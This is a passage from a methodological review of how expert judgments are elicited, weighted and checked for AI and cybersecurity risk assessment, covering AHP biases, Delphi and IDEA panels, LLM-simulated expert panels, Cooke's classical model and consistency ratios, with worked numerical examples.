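Responses to the verbal labels in AHP support the same conclusion. "Strongly more important" stands for a ratio of 5 on the standard scale but only 2.33 on the balanced one. People chose the phrase about equally often on the two scales, in 22% and 18% of comparisons, which suggests they weren't thinking about the ratios. With two categories, the same phrase therefore produces a top weight of 0.83 or 0.70, depending on which scale the questionnaire's designer chose.

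The standard scale also limits how large a weight can be. Marttunen and colleagues note that the maximum weight is 0.75 with four objectives and 0.50 with ten. An expert who rates one of ten objectives "extremely" more important than each of the other nine can give it a weight of only 9 ÷ (9 + 9) = 0.5. An expert using AHP with this scale to weight the ten AIVSS factors therefore could not express the view that one factor accounts for 80% of the danger.

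Students choosing jobs online are not security experts, and they had no analyst to question odd answers. Pöyhönen expects a skilled analyst to reduce these biases, although she had only preliminary evidence. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude that practitioners may choose whichever methods they like, but should use more than one and look into any differences between the results. That advice is sensible when no true weights exist to compare against. They also cite an earlier experiment with known true weights, in which Schoner and Wedley found AHP less accurate than a procedure similar to SMART.

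### Ranges, equal weights and split categories

Three other biases can affect weights under several of these methods. One is the neglect of ranges, described earlier. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people neglected ranges more when they stated ratios of importance directly than when the researchers estimated the weights by regression. Letting people rely on whatever range seemed natural to them did not produce better weights.

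Stating the range may not be enough either. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen showed the ranges to some of their AHP users but not to others, and found no clear difference in the weights. But all the subjects had seen the ranges elsewhere in the experiment, so both groups may have taken them into account or both ignored them.

Experts also tend to set weights too close to equal. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, count this among the main cognitive biases in weighting. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suppose that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. If so, a panel that gives weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 may believe that the criteria differ much more in importance than those weights show.

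The evidence for this bias is mixed. Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of it in 61 real environmental and energy analyses. They also warn against inferring it from group averages, which tend towards equality because differences between experts cancel out. If three experts each give a different category a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, the average is one third for every category, although none of the experts wanted equal weights.

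There is stronger evidence that splitting a category raises its total weight. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) ran an early experiment on this in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, and Marttunen and colleagues report that weights changed after a split in all five studies they found. In one of Pöyhönen's examples, there were two broad objectives, one with two parts and the other with four. When the subjects weighted the objectives directly, each got about half of the total on average. When they weighted the six parts separately, the weights of the second objective's four parts added up to 0.64.

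Individual subjects again differed from the average. One subject in the same data gave the second objective a weight of 0.77 when weighting it directly and 0.79 when weighting its parts. For some other subjects, splitting an objective lowered its weight. Warning people about the bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training with local residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river system, and the bias still appeared.

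Some AI frameworks build this effect into their scoring rules. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) lists 64 observable factors and offers a rule of thumb for turning them into ratings from 1 to 5. An assessor starts at 1 and adds a level for each relevant factor. For the exposure of sensitive data, Murphy and Matthews count three impact factors (many users, very sensitive data and very valuable data), which makes the impact at least 4, or "High". If someone split "very sensitive data" into health records and financial records, a system holding both would reach 5 even though its data had not changed. Murphy and Matthews tell assessors to treat the rule as a flexible guideline, but the number of factors on the list still affects the rating, and assessors see no explicit weight that they could question.

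Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, recommend swing weighting with explicit ranges, ranking the objectives before assigning ratios, and checking one method against another. To reduce splitting bias, they suggest weighting the main categories first and then dividing each weight among its parts. Marttunen and colleagues found that this introduces another bias, because people avoid giving a main category a very high or very low weight. Each part of a category with few parts therefore tends to get more weight than each part of a category with many.

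### An AHP ranking of attacks on machine learning

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) used AHP to build a CVSS-style severity score. The score was meant to compare attacks such as evasion (inputs designed to fool a model), poisoning (corrupting its training data) and model extraction (copying a model by querying it).

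The features of an attack form a hierarchy with four main branches: what the attacker needs, the attack's impact, its complexity and its performance. The first branch includes the attacker's access to data and models, and the attacker's knowledge of them. Eight experts in adversarial machine learning and cybersecurity used a spreadsheet to compare pairs of items at the same level of the hierarchy on a nine-level scale. For example, they judged which is harder for an attacker to get, and by how much: access to substitute data similar to the training data, or access to the system's sensors.

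The researchers calculated each expert's consistency ratio while the expert was still answering. If the ratio exceeded 0.1, they asked the expert to revise the answers, and all eight experts' final ratios were below that limit. The researchers measured agreement between the experts with Kendall's W, which was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They called this strong, though Kendall's W compares only the order of the experts' rankings, not the sizes of their weights. They then averaged the experts' weights.

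Among the impacts, information disclosure got a weight of 0.081, tampering 0.066 and denial of service 0.024. Among the features of the target system, A/B testing, in which the operator tries a new model on a small share of live data, got 0.095 as an obstacle to attackers, while a basic pipeline got 0.013. The most important of the main branches was what the attacker needs. Features that make an attack harder lower its score.

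Model extraction through queries had the highest final score, 8.0, and an evasion attack that needs only the model's decisions scored 7.9. Poisoning attacks by someone with full knowledge of the system had the lowest score, 5.6. Bitton and colleagues explain that poisoning scored low despite its impact because the attacker needs write access to the training data.

These weights mix empirical judgments, such as how hard it is to access training data, with judgments that depend partly on values, such as how much worse disclosure is than denial of service. At the top of the hierarchy, the experts had to compare an attacker's requirements with the damage an attack does, and these have no common unit. An expert who thinks mainly about likelihood and one who thinks mainly about damage could reasonably give opposite answers.

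Bitton and colleagues also didn't use the experts' impact weights in their worked example, which compares two attacks on a fictional company by multiplying likelihood by impact. They gave the evasion attack, which involves tampering, an impact of 0.33, and the poisoning attack, which involves tampering and denial of service, 0.66. These values treat the three impacts as equal and give risks of 0.2 for evasion and 0.1 for poisoning. If the experts' weights are rescaled to add to 1, the impacts become 0.39 and 0.53, and the risks 0.23 and 0.08. The evasion attack still ranks first, but its risk is about three times that of the poisoning attack instead of twice.

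## Combining experts and testing their accuracy

Elicitation produces a set of answers from each expert on a panel. Merging these sets involves giving each expert a weight, which determines how much that person's answers count in the panel's result and is separate from the weight of any risk category. When Bitton and colleagues averaged the weights set by their eight experts, they counted each expert's answers equally.

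Suppose two experts disagree about the three categories in the running example.

| | Misuse | Data leakage | System failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expert 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Merged, experts weighted 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Merged, experts weighted 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

If the two experts are weighted equally, system B is riskier than system A, scoring 5.45 to A's 4.90. If expert 1 gets four times as much weight as expert 2, A is riskier, scoring 5.44 to B's 5.18, even though neither expert has changed their judgment of any risk.

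### Averaging

A simple average is the default, but it can go wrong when experts estimate quantities such as the number of attacks in a year. Cooke (2025) found in *Wisdom or Madness* that experts' percentage errors have very fat tails. This means a few answers are wildly wrong, and they can shift the average a long way.

In one exercise for the US Centers for Disease Control, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but the average of the experts' middle estimates was 533. The analysts also used ranges given by the experts to build a probability distribution for each one, then averaged the distributions. The median of the combined distribution was close to 200. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared the two approaches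 on 570 such predictions. Errors from averaging the middle estimates were typically 1.46 times as large as those from averaging the distributions.

Averaging the ends of the ranges is also a mistake. If one expert is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6. Each expert thinks there is at most a 10% chance that the number is in that range, yet it is as narrow as either of theirs. Averaging the distributions shows the disagreement, because half of the probability stays near each expert's range.

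### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, developed at RAND in the 1950s, is designed to improve experts' answers before they are averaged. Experts first answer alone and write down their reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers. The cycle usually runs for two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the others by reputation, and the written reasons often show that two people have read a question differently.

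The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a variant in which the experts also talk to each other. For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is supposed to reduce overconfidence, because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow when asked for a fixed level such as 90%. The experts then discuss their differences with a facilitator's help and privately give second estimates, which the analyst combines.

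Experts may revise their answers because they have heard a good argument or because they don't like being the outlier. The final answers look the same in both cases, so a narrower spread of answers is weak evidence that the panel has become more accurate.

### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

The largest exercise of this kind for AI risk is the MIT-led study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated only the domains they said they knew among the 24 in the MIT AI Risk Repository, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

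For each domain, the experts each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once for a business-as-usual scenario and once for a scenario in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

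Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% in five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. It was at least 5% in all 24. Adding these figures would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the same event could fall into several domains.

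The study's strict consensus rule required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to be exactly on it. But Saeri's team applied this rule only to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. They considered it unsuitable for probability distributions, and they report that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophes are. It is therefore a misreading to cite the study as a consensus on the size of AI risks.

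The main text gives no figure for how far answers moved between rounds, and any such figure would be hard to interpret for two reasons. The survey filled in each expert's previous answers in later rounds, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Also, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds, so the spread of answers could have narrowed or widened without anyone changing their mind.

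### Turning the Delphi results into weights

Framework developers might convert these results into category weights. The table shows two ways to do this for the five domains with the highest average severity, rated on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Each method divides a domain's figure by the total for the five.

| Domain | Average severity | Probability of catastrophe | Weight from severity | Weight from probability |
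|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Average severity gives nearly equal weights, while the probability of catastrophe gives dangerous capabilities about 1.7 times the weight of false information. Both columns come from the same experts' answers. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, a website that presents the results, lets visitors switch between the two measures.

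Average severity is a worse measure than the probability of catastrophe because it treats the five severity levels as evenly spaced. The study defined "substantial" physical harm as 1 to 99 casualties and "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, so two steps on the scale can multiply the harm by more than 10,000. The probability of catastrophe avoids this problem, but it ignores smaller harms and the estimates are imprecise. The 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and false information (8.9% to 18.1%) overlap.

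A third survey question, which asked the experts to name the three domains that worried them most, gave yet another ordering. The domain covering overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24 on this question, but twentieth by severity.

Any weights taken from the study would have some problems. The experts estimated harm to the whole world over five years, but a company scoring its own chatbot needs to know how much harm that chatbot could do at the top of each scale. Some domains also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so giving both domains their full weight would count the same danger twice. Finally, the severity scale contains value judgments that the experts did not make. Saeri and colleagues placed authoritarian lock-in at the same level as a million deaths, but they acknowledge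 that it may belong closer to 100 million.

The results are more useful as a starting point for the probability part of a weight. A government agency that ranks risks to society could begin with the experts' distributions, choose its own loss for each level of harm, and calculate expected losses. A hospital could also use the ratings of 14 economic sectors to decide which risks to look at first, since the experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to privacy loss, discrimination and overreliance.

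### Estimating the steps of an attack

The research organisation SaferAI asks experts about much narrower quantities. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain that they rely on experts because little data exists on harm that can be directly linked to AI. They say this lack of data also makes it hard to test risk models against actual outcomes.

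Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. In each scenario,

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code on it. Each expert estimates how these numbers would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking tasks up to a given difficulty. The result is in dollars, so the model needs no category weights.

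SaferAI ran a human panel for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave two rounds of estimates under the IDEA protocol, with a workshop in between led by superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. A full set was 50 estimates per expert per round, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability each. The simulation that combined the estimates weighted the experts equally.

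The experts differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1. One expert's figure for attacks with AI help was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The researchers also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they knew their peers disagreed. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. These correlations give some indication of how the experts handled disagreement, but they don't measure accuracy. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

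### Simulated experts

Collecting fifty estimates for one scenario took a lot of expert time, so SaferAI used a language model to produce the estimates for all nine scenarios. It prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert reviewed the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the formula multiplies three quantities. If a simulated panel's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half the human figures, its total is an eighth of the human total. Murray and colleagues found that the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's.

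Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more thoroughly. Each panel had five personas and a mediator, all played by language models, and the mediator summarised the answers between rounds. Since nobody knows the true probability of most attacks, they first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI agent's success rate, and asked a panel to predict it from the other agents' results and a description of the hidden agent.

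Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of the panels' accuracy disappeared, so the models were using what they knew about the agents. The test checked the panels' estimates against actual results, but it was easier than risk assessment because the panels could see how very similar systems had done on the same tasks.

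The comparisons with human panels gave mixed results:

- In an earlier study of AI help with malware, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by 5 percentage points on average. A second human panel differed from the first by 16.6.
- In SaferAI's ransomware study, the simulated panels were close to the humans on probabilities but not always on counts. Opus 4.1 expected AI to increase the number of attackers and attempts by more than the humans did, at high levels of capability.
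- In a study of sea-level rise, both simulated panels put the ice sheets' contribution by 2050 under high warming at about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm.

One of the gaps in the ransomware study came from the wording. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two, although the question asked how much a victim pays when it does pay. With clearer wording, the GPT-5.1 panel's answers came within 6% of the human median. A human panel could misread a question in the same way, and few organisations could afford to bring it back.

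The five simulated experts are also much less independent than five people. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, the personas' estimates were only 0.5 points apart. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the differences between models. The experts' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

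Matching a human panel is only an achievement if the human panel is accurate, which neither of these comparisons could establish.

### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for testing experts, known as the classical model. Each expert answers the study's questions and a set of calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst knows them or will learn them later. The method gives more weight to experts who did well on the calibration questions.

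For each question, an expert usually gives three numbers: a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answer should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th percentile and the median 45% of the time, and so on. The calibration score measures how well the results fit this pattern:

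calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ))

N is the number of questions, the pᵢ are the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), the sᵢ are the observed shares, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is a p-value, roughly the chance that an expert whose probabilities were right would do at least this badly through bad luck.

For example, suppose an expert gives a median and a 90% range for each of ten questions. Half the true answers fall above the expert's medians and half below, and any answers outside the ranges are split evenly between the high and low ends. The expert scores 0.83 if the ranges contain eight of the ten answers, 0.10 if they contain six, and 0.002 if they contain four.

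An expert could do well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so the classical model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. It compares the expert's distribution with a background distribution, often one that spreads probability evenly over the whole plausible range:

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ)

Each rᵢ is the share of the background distribution that falls in the expert's i-th interval. If the plausible range is 0 to 100, an expert whose percentile estimates are 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one whose estimates are 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76.

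An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. Suppose a cautious expert gives the wide ranges and gets eight of ten answers inside them, while a bold expert gives the narrow ranges and gets four. The products are 0.187 and 0.003, so the cautious expert gets about 98% of the weight. Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands and information scores usually differ much less, so an expert who is often wrong can't make up for it by giving narrow ranges. The full method also sets a minimum calibration score, chosen to make the combined panel perform as well as possible, and gives no weight to experts below it.

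Most experts do badly on this test. Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 professional studies with 530 experts and found that about three quarters of the experts failed at the 5% level, with calibration scores below 0.05.

### Does weighting experts by performance help?

Performance weights will look good on the questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore calculated the weights from 80% of the calibration questions in each study and tested them on the other 20%. For a study with ten questions, they trained on eight and tested on two, repeating this for all 45 possible splits. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the probability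 of it doing better in 42 or more would be about 2 in 10 million.

Performance weighting had the higher combined score, which is calibration multiplied by information, because its ranges were much narrower. Equal weighting was slightly better calibrated on the held-out questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Narrower ranges justify that loss of calibration for someone who needs a usable estimate, but a regulator who mainly fears being overconfident could reasonably prefer equal weights.

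Performance weights also seem to help with single best estimates, which the method was not designed to improve. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of older studies in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median for 74% of 75 million test predictions. Many of those predictions reuse the same questions in different splits, so the number of independent tests is far smaller.

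One of Clemen's two objections in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008) was that the scoring might not reward experts for giving their honest beliefs on each question. Colson and Cooke reply that honesty is the best strategy over a large set of questions. But their studies had between 7 and 17 calibration questions each, well short of a large set.

Clemen's other objection was that performance weights might not do better on new questions. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen raised. In a preliminary test, Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Other researchers later used the same approach and found a significant advantage with 28 studies but no significant advantage with 40.

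Colson and Cooke argue that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, so the combined probability of tails is 50%. If one tails result is removed, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the combined probability of tails falls to 32%. The method then has to use that lower probability to predict the missing tails. The reverse happens when a heads result is removed. The bias is real, but it doesn't show that the early null results would have been positive without it.

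Holding out 20% of the questions leaves only two for testing, which is too few to measure anyone's calibration very well. The weights can also depend heavily on which questions are in the training set. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts, eight experts received some weight in at least one split, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 across splits. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results support the method in general, but not the particular weights in any one study.

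They also tried a test that doesn't split the questions. They shuffled each panel's answers at random among its members, 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions, when luck would produce two or three such studies. Some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, although the researchers estimate that about a fifth of the panels may show no real differences.

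Other critics doubt that a few questions can measure real expertise in a subject. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replies that these critics ignore the large body of published performance data. That reply holds for questions that resemble the calibration questions. However, Cooke co-authored both main evaluations, and the true answers to the questions the studies were set up to address rarely become known.

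Calibration questions could test the probability part of an AI risk panel's category weights. Before members set the weights, an organiser could ask each of them how many data leaks of a certain kind companies will report in the next three months, then compare their answers with the reported number. No such question could test a member's view that one attack is as bad as 17 leaks. If a well-calibrated expert were given 98% of the say over the loss figures, the panel would be settling a question of values by forecasting skill.

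### How well AI experts have forecast

The best available evidence on AI forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of 172 questions to be settled.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the actual outcomes. The first three rows cover benchmarks that test language models on mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

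| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The domain experts did better on these four questions, but four closely related questions are a small sample. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but they did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That supports using a panel instead of one expert, even if the organiser cannot tell who is best.

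These results are a reason to distrust old probability estimates that depend on what AI models can do. If a panel in 2022 gave AI-assisted cyberattacks a low weight because it expected models to be poor at reasoning for years, the weight was probably out of date long before anyone revised it. But it would be wrong to raise every risk estimate in response, because the questions were about test scores, and a model's ability to do mathematics doesn't show how often people will use it to cause harm. Saeri and colleagues warn of an error in the other direction, since earlier research found that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. An expert who underestimates how fast models improve could still overestimate the damage they will do.

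The correlations between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore did not show whose views on long-term risks to trust, which the tournament's organisers had also hoped to learn. Weighting the participants by their short-term accuracy, in line with Cooke's method, would probably have left the panel's estimates of those long-term risks about the same.

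## What consistency shows

Cooke's method requires questions with known answers. Bitton and colleagues had none for their eight experts, so they reported instead that each expert's judgments were consistent and that the experts' rankings were similar. Both findings are often called consistency, as are two other kinds of finding.

| Kind of consistency | What it means | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
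| Internal consistency | One expert's judgments don't contradict each other | Consistency ratio |
| Stability | The expert gives the same answers when asked again | Test-retest correlation |
| Agreement between experts | Different people give similar answers | Kendall's W for rankings, kappa for labels |
| Agreement between frameworks | Different frameworks rank or label risks alike | Rank correlation or kappa |

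Consistency is easy to confuse with agreement among experts. *Assessing Financial Statement Risks among MCDM Techniques* (Abdullah, Revzon and Abdullah, 2025) uses AHP to rank the financial risks of a vegetable oil company, and describes the consistency ratio as a check on the "degree of agreement among expert estimates". But the ratio comes from a single matrix of comparisons, so it can't show whether a second expert would have filled in the matrix the same way.

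### Stability and agreement

A high test-retest correlation can hide changes that matter. Suppose an expert gives misuse, leakage and failure weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in March, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in June. The correlation between the two sets is 0.997, yet system B scores as riskier in March (5.3 to 5.2) and system A does in June (5.7 to 5.1). A proper retest also requires experts to answer without being shown earlier answers. The later rounds of the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues don't qualify, because the experts saw their own earlier answers and a summary of everyone else's.

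Analysts calculate Kendall's W from the experts' rankings. With m experts and n categories,

W = 12·S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

To find S, the analyst adds up the ranks each category received, then sums the squared differences between these totals and their average. If two experts rank misuse first, leakage second and failure third, and a third expert swaps the first two, the totals are 4, 5 and 9, so S is 14 and W is 0.78. W depends only on the order of the weights, not their sizes. An expert with weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 and another with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 therefore have a W of 1, even though the first would rate system A as riskier and the second would rate system B as riskier.

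Kappa measures how often two sources give the same label, after allowing for chance. Suppose two frameworks each label half of the same 20 threats "high" and the rest "low", and their labels match for 14 threats. Chance alone would produce about 10 matches, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Real frameworks seldom share a list of threats, so someone first has to decide which categories correspond, and that decision can raise or lower kappa.

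Whether a panel counts as agreeing also depends on the threshold chosen. Saeri's team required 60% of answers to fall exactly on the median according to their main text, but 50% according to their supplement. By their rule, experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" and 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. The scale probably contributes to this, because answers around a median of 5, the highest option, can spread only downward.

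### Calculating the consistency ratio

In AHP, the matrix of comparisons multiplies its principal eigenvector by a number λ, the principal eigenvalue. If the comparisons are perfectly consistent, λ equals n, the number of categories. Contradictions make it larger. The consistency ratio (CR) rescales the excess:

CI = (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1)

CR = CI ÷ RI

CI is the consistency index. RI, the random index, is the average CI of matrices filled in at random. *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026) lists an RI of 0.58 for three categories. Analysts usually accept a consistency ratio (CR) of up to 0.10.

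Take the expert from the AHP example, whose first two answers, 2 and 2, imply that misuse is four times as important as failure. If the expert says four, the CR is 0. If the expert says eight, the calculation goes like this:

1. The implied answer divided by the stated one is t = 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5.
2. For three categories, λ = 1 + ∛t + 1 ÷ ∛t, which is 1 + 0.794 + 1.260 = 3.054.
3. CI is (3.054 − 3) ÷ 2 = 0.027.
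4. CR is 0.027 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.05, which passes.

The table gives the results for four possible answers.

| Misuse compared with failure | CR | Weights (misuse, leakage, failure) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.571, 0.286, 0.143 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.643, 0.255, 0.101 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.493, 0.311, 0.196 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.413, 0.327, 0.260 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

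Answers of 8 and 2 each differ from the consistent answer, 4, by a factor of two, so they have the same consistency ratio and both pass. But they put different systems first, so a contradiction small enough to pass can still affect which system an organisation deals with first.

The check is also easy to pass with so few categories. Every whole number from 2 to 9 would pass as the third answer here. Someone who picked all three comparisons at random from the 17 values on the scale (1 to 9 and their reciprocals) would pass about 22% of the time.

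*Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees* (2021) distinguishes ordinal from cardinal consistency, which helps explain these results. Ordinal consistency requires only that the order hold, so if misuse outranks leakage and leakage outranks failure, misuse must outrank failure. Cardinal consistency also requires the ratios to multiply correctly. Answers of 8 and 2 break only the cardinal requirement, while an answer of 1 breaks both.

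### Where the 0.10 limit comes from

Saaty first proposed a limit of 0.1 for the consistency index itself. Obata and Shiraishi say this limit had no theoretical basis. He later divided the index by the random index, to allow for the number of categories, and kept the 0.1 limit. It now means that an expert's answers may be at most a tenth as inconsistent as random ones.

Researchers calculate the random index by generating many matrices with entries drawn at random from the 1 to 9 scale and its reciprocals, then averaging their consistency indices. Ágoston and Csató (2021), in *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices*, note that published values differ slightly because the simulations differed. They also concede that a sharp cut-off is strange for a concept as vague as "large inconsistency", but treat the 10% rule as an established standard.

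Random answers may be the wrong comparison. *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (2025) argues that they don't resemble the choices of people who are thinking about the question. Being ten times more consistent than random is a low bar for a security expert. The same paper gives a stricter limit of 0.05 for three or four categories, which the answer of 8 only just meets, at 0.046.

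It is also unclear whether a ratio of 0.08 means the same thing for three categories as for ten. Obata and Shiraishi suggest testing an index by leaving out each category in turn, calculating the index for each smaller set, and checking whether the average equals the index for the full set. An index that averages the contradictions over every group of three categories passes this test.

Other indices can give the opposite result for the same answers. Koczkodaj's index measures the worst contradiction in any group of three. Its proposed limit is one third, according to *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015). With a stated 8 and an implied 4, the index is 0.5, so the expert fails. Bozóki (2013) reports in *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* that only Saaty's ratio has a generally accepted limit, which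 may explain why so many studies use it.

### An expert who reverses every answer

A more basic problem, which a better limit would not solve, is that two experts can give opposite answers and both have a ratio of 0. Suppose a second expert reverses every answer of the perfectly consistent one, so that misuse is half as important as leakage, leakage is half as important as failure, and misuse is a quarter as important as failure. Half of a half is a quarter, so the second expert's answers are also perfectly consistent.

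| | Misuse | Leakage | Failure | CR | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Reversed expert | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0 | 3.4 | 6.0 |

The two experts give the same weights in reverse order and disagree about which system is riskier. If both are answering the same question about expected harm, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the ratio can't show which.

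A better index of internal consistency would not help validate the weights. Brunelli (2015), in *Studying a set of properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, argues that any such index should give a set of comparisons and its reversal the same score, because reversing preferences changes their direction but not their structure. Saaty's ratio always meets this condition, even for inconsistent answers, because reversing the comparisons swaps the rows and columns of the matrix, which doesn't change its eigenvalues.

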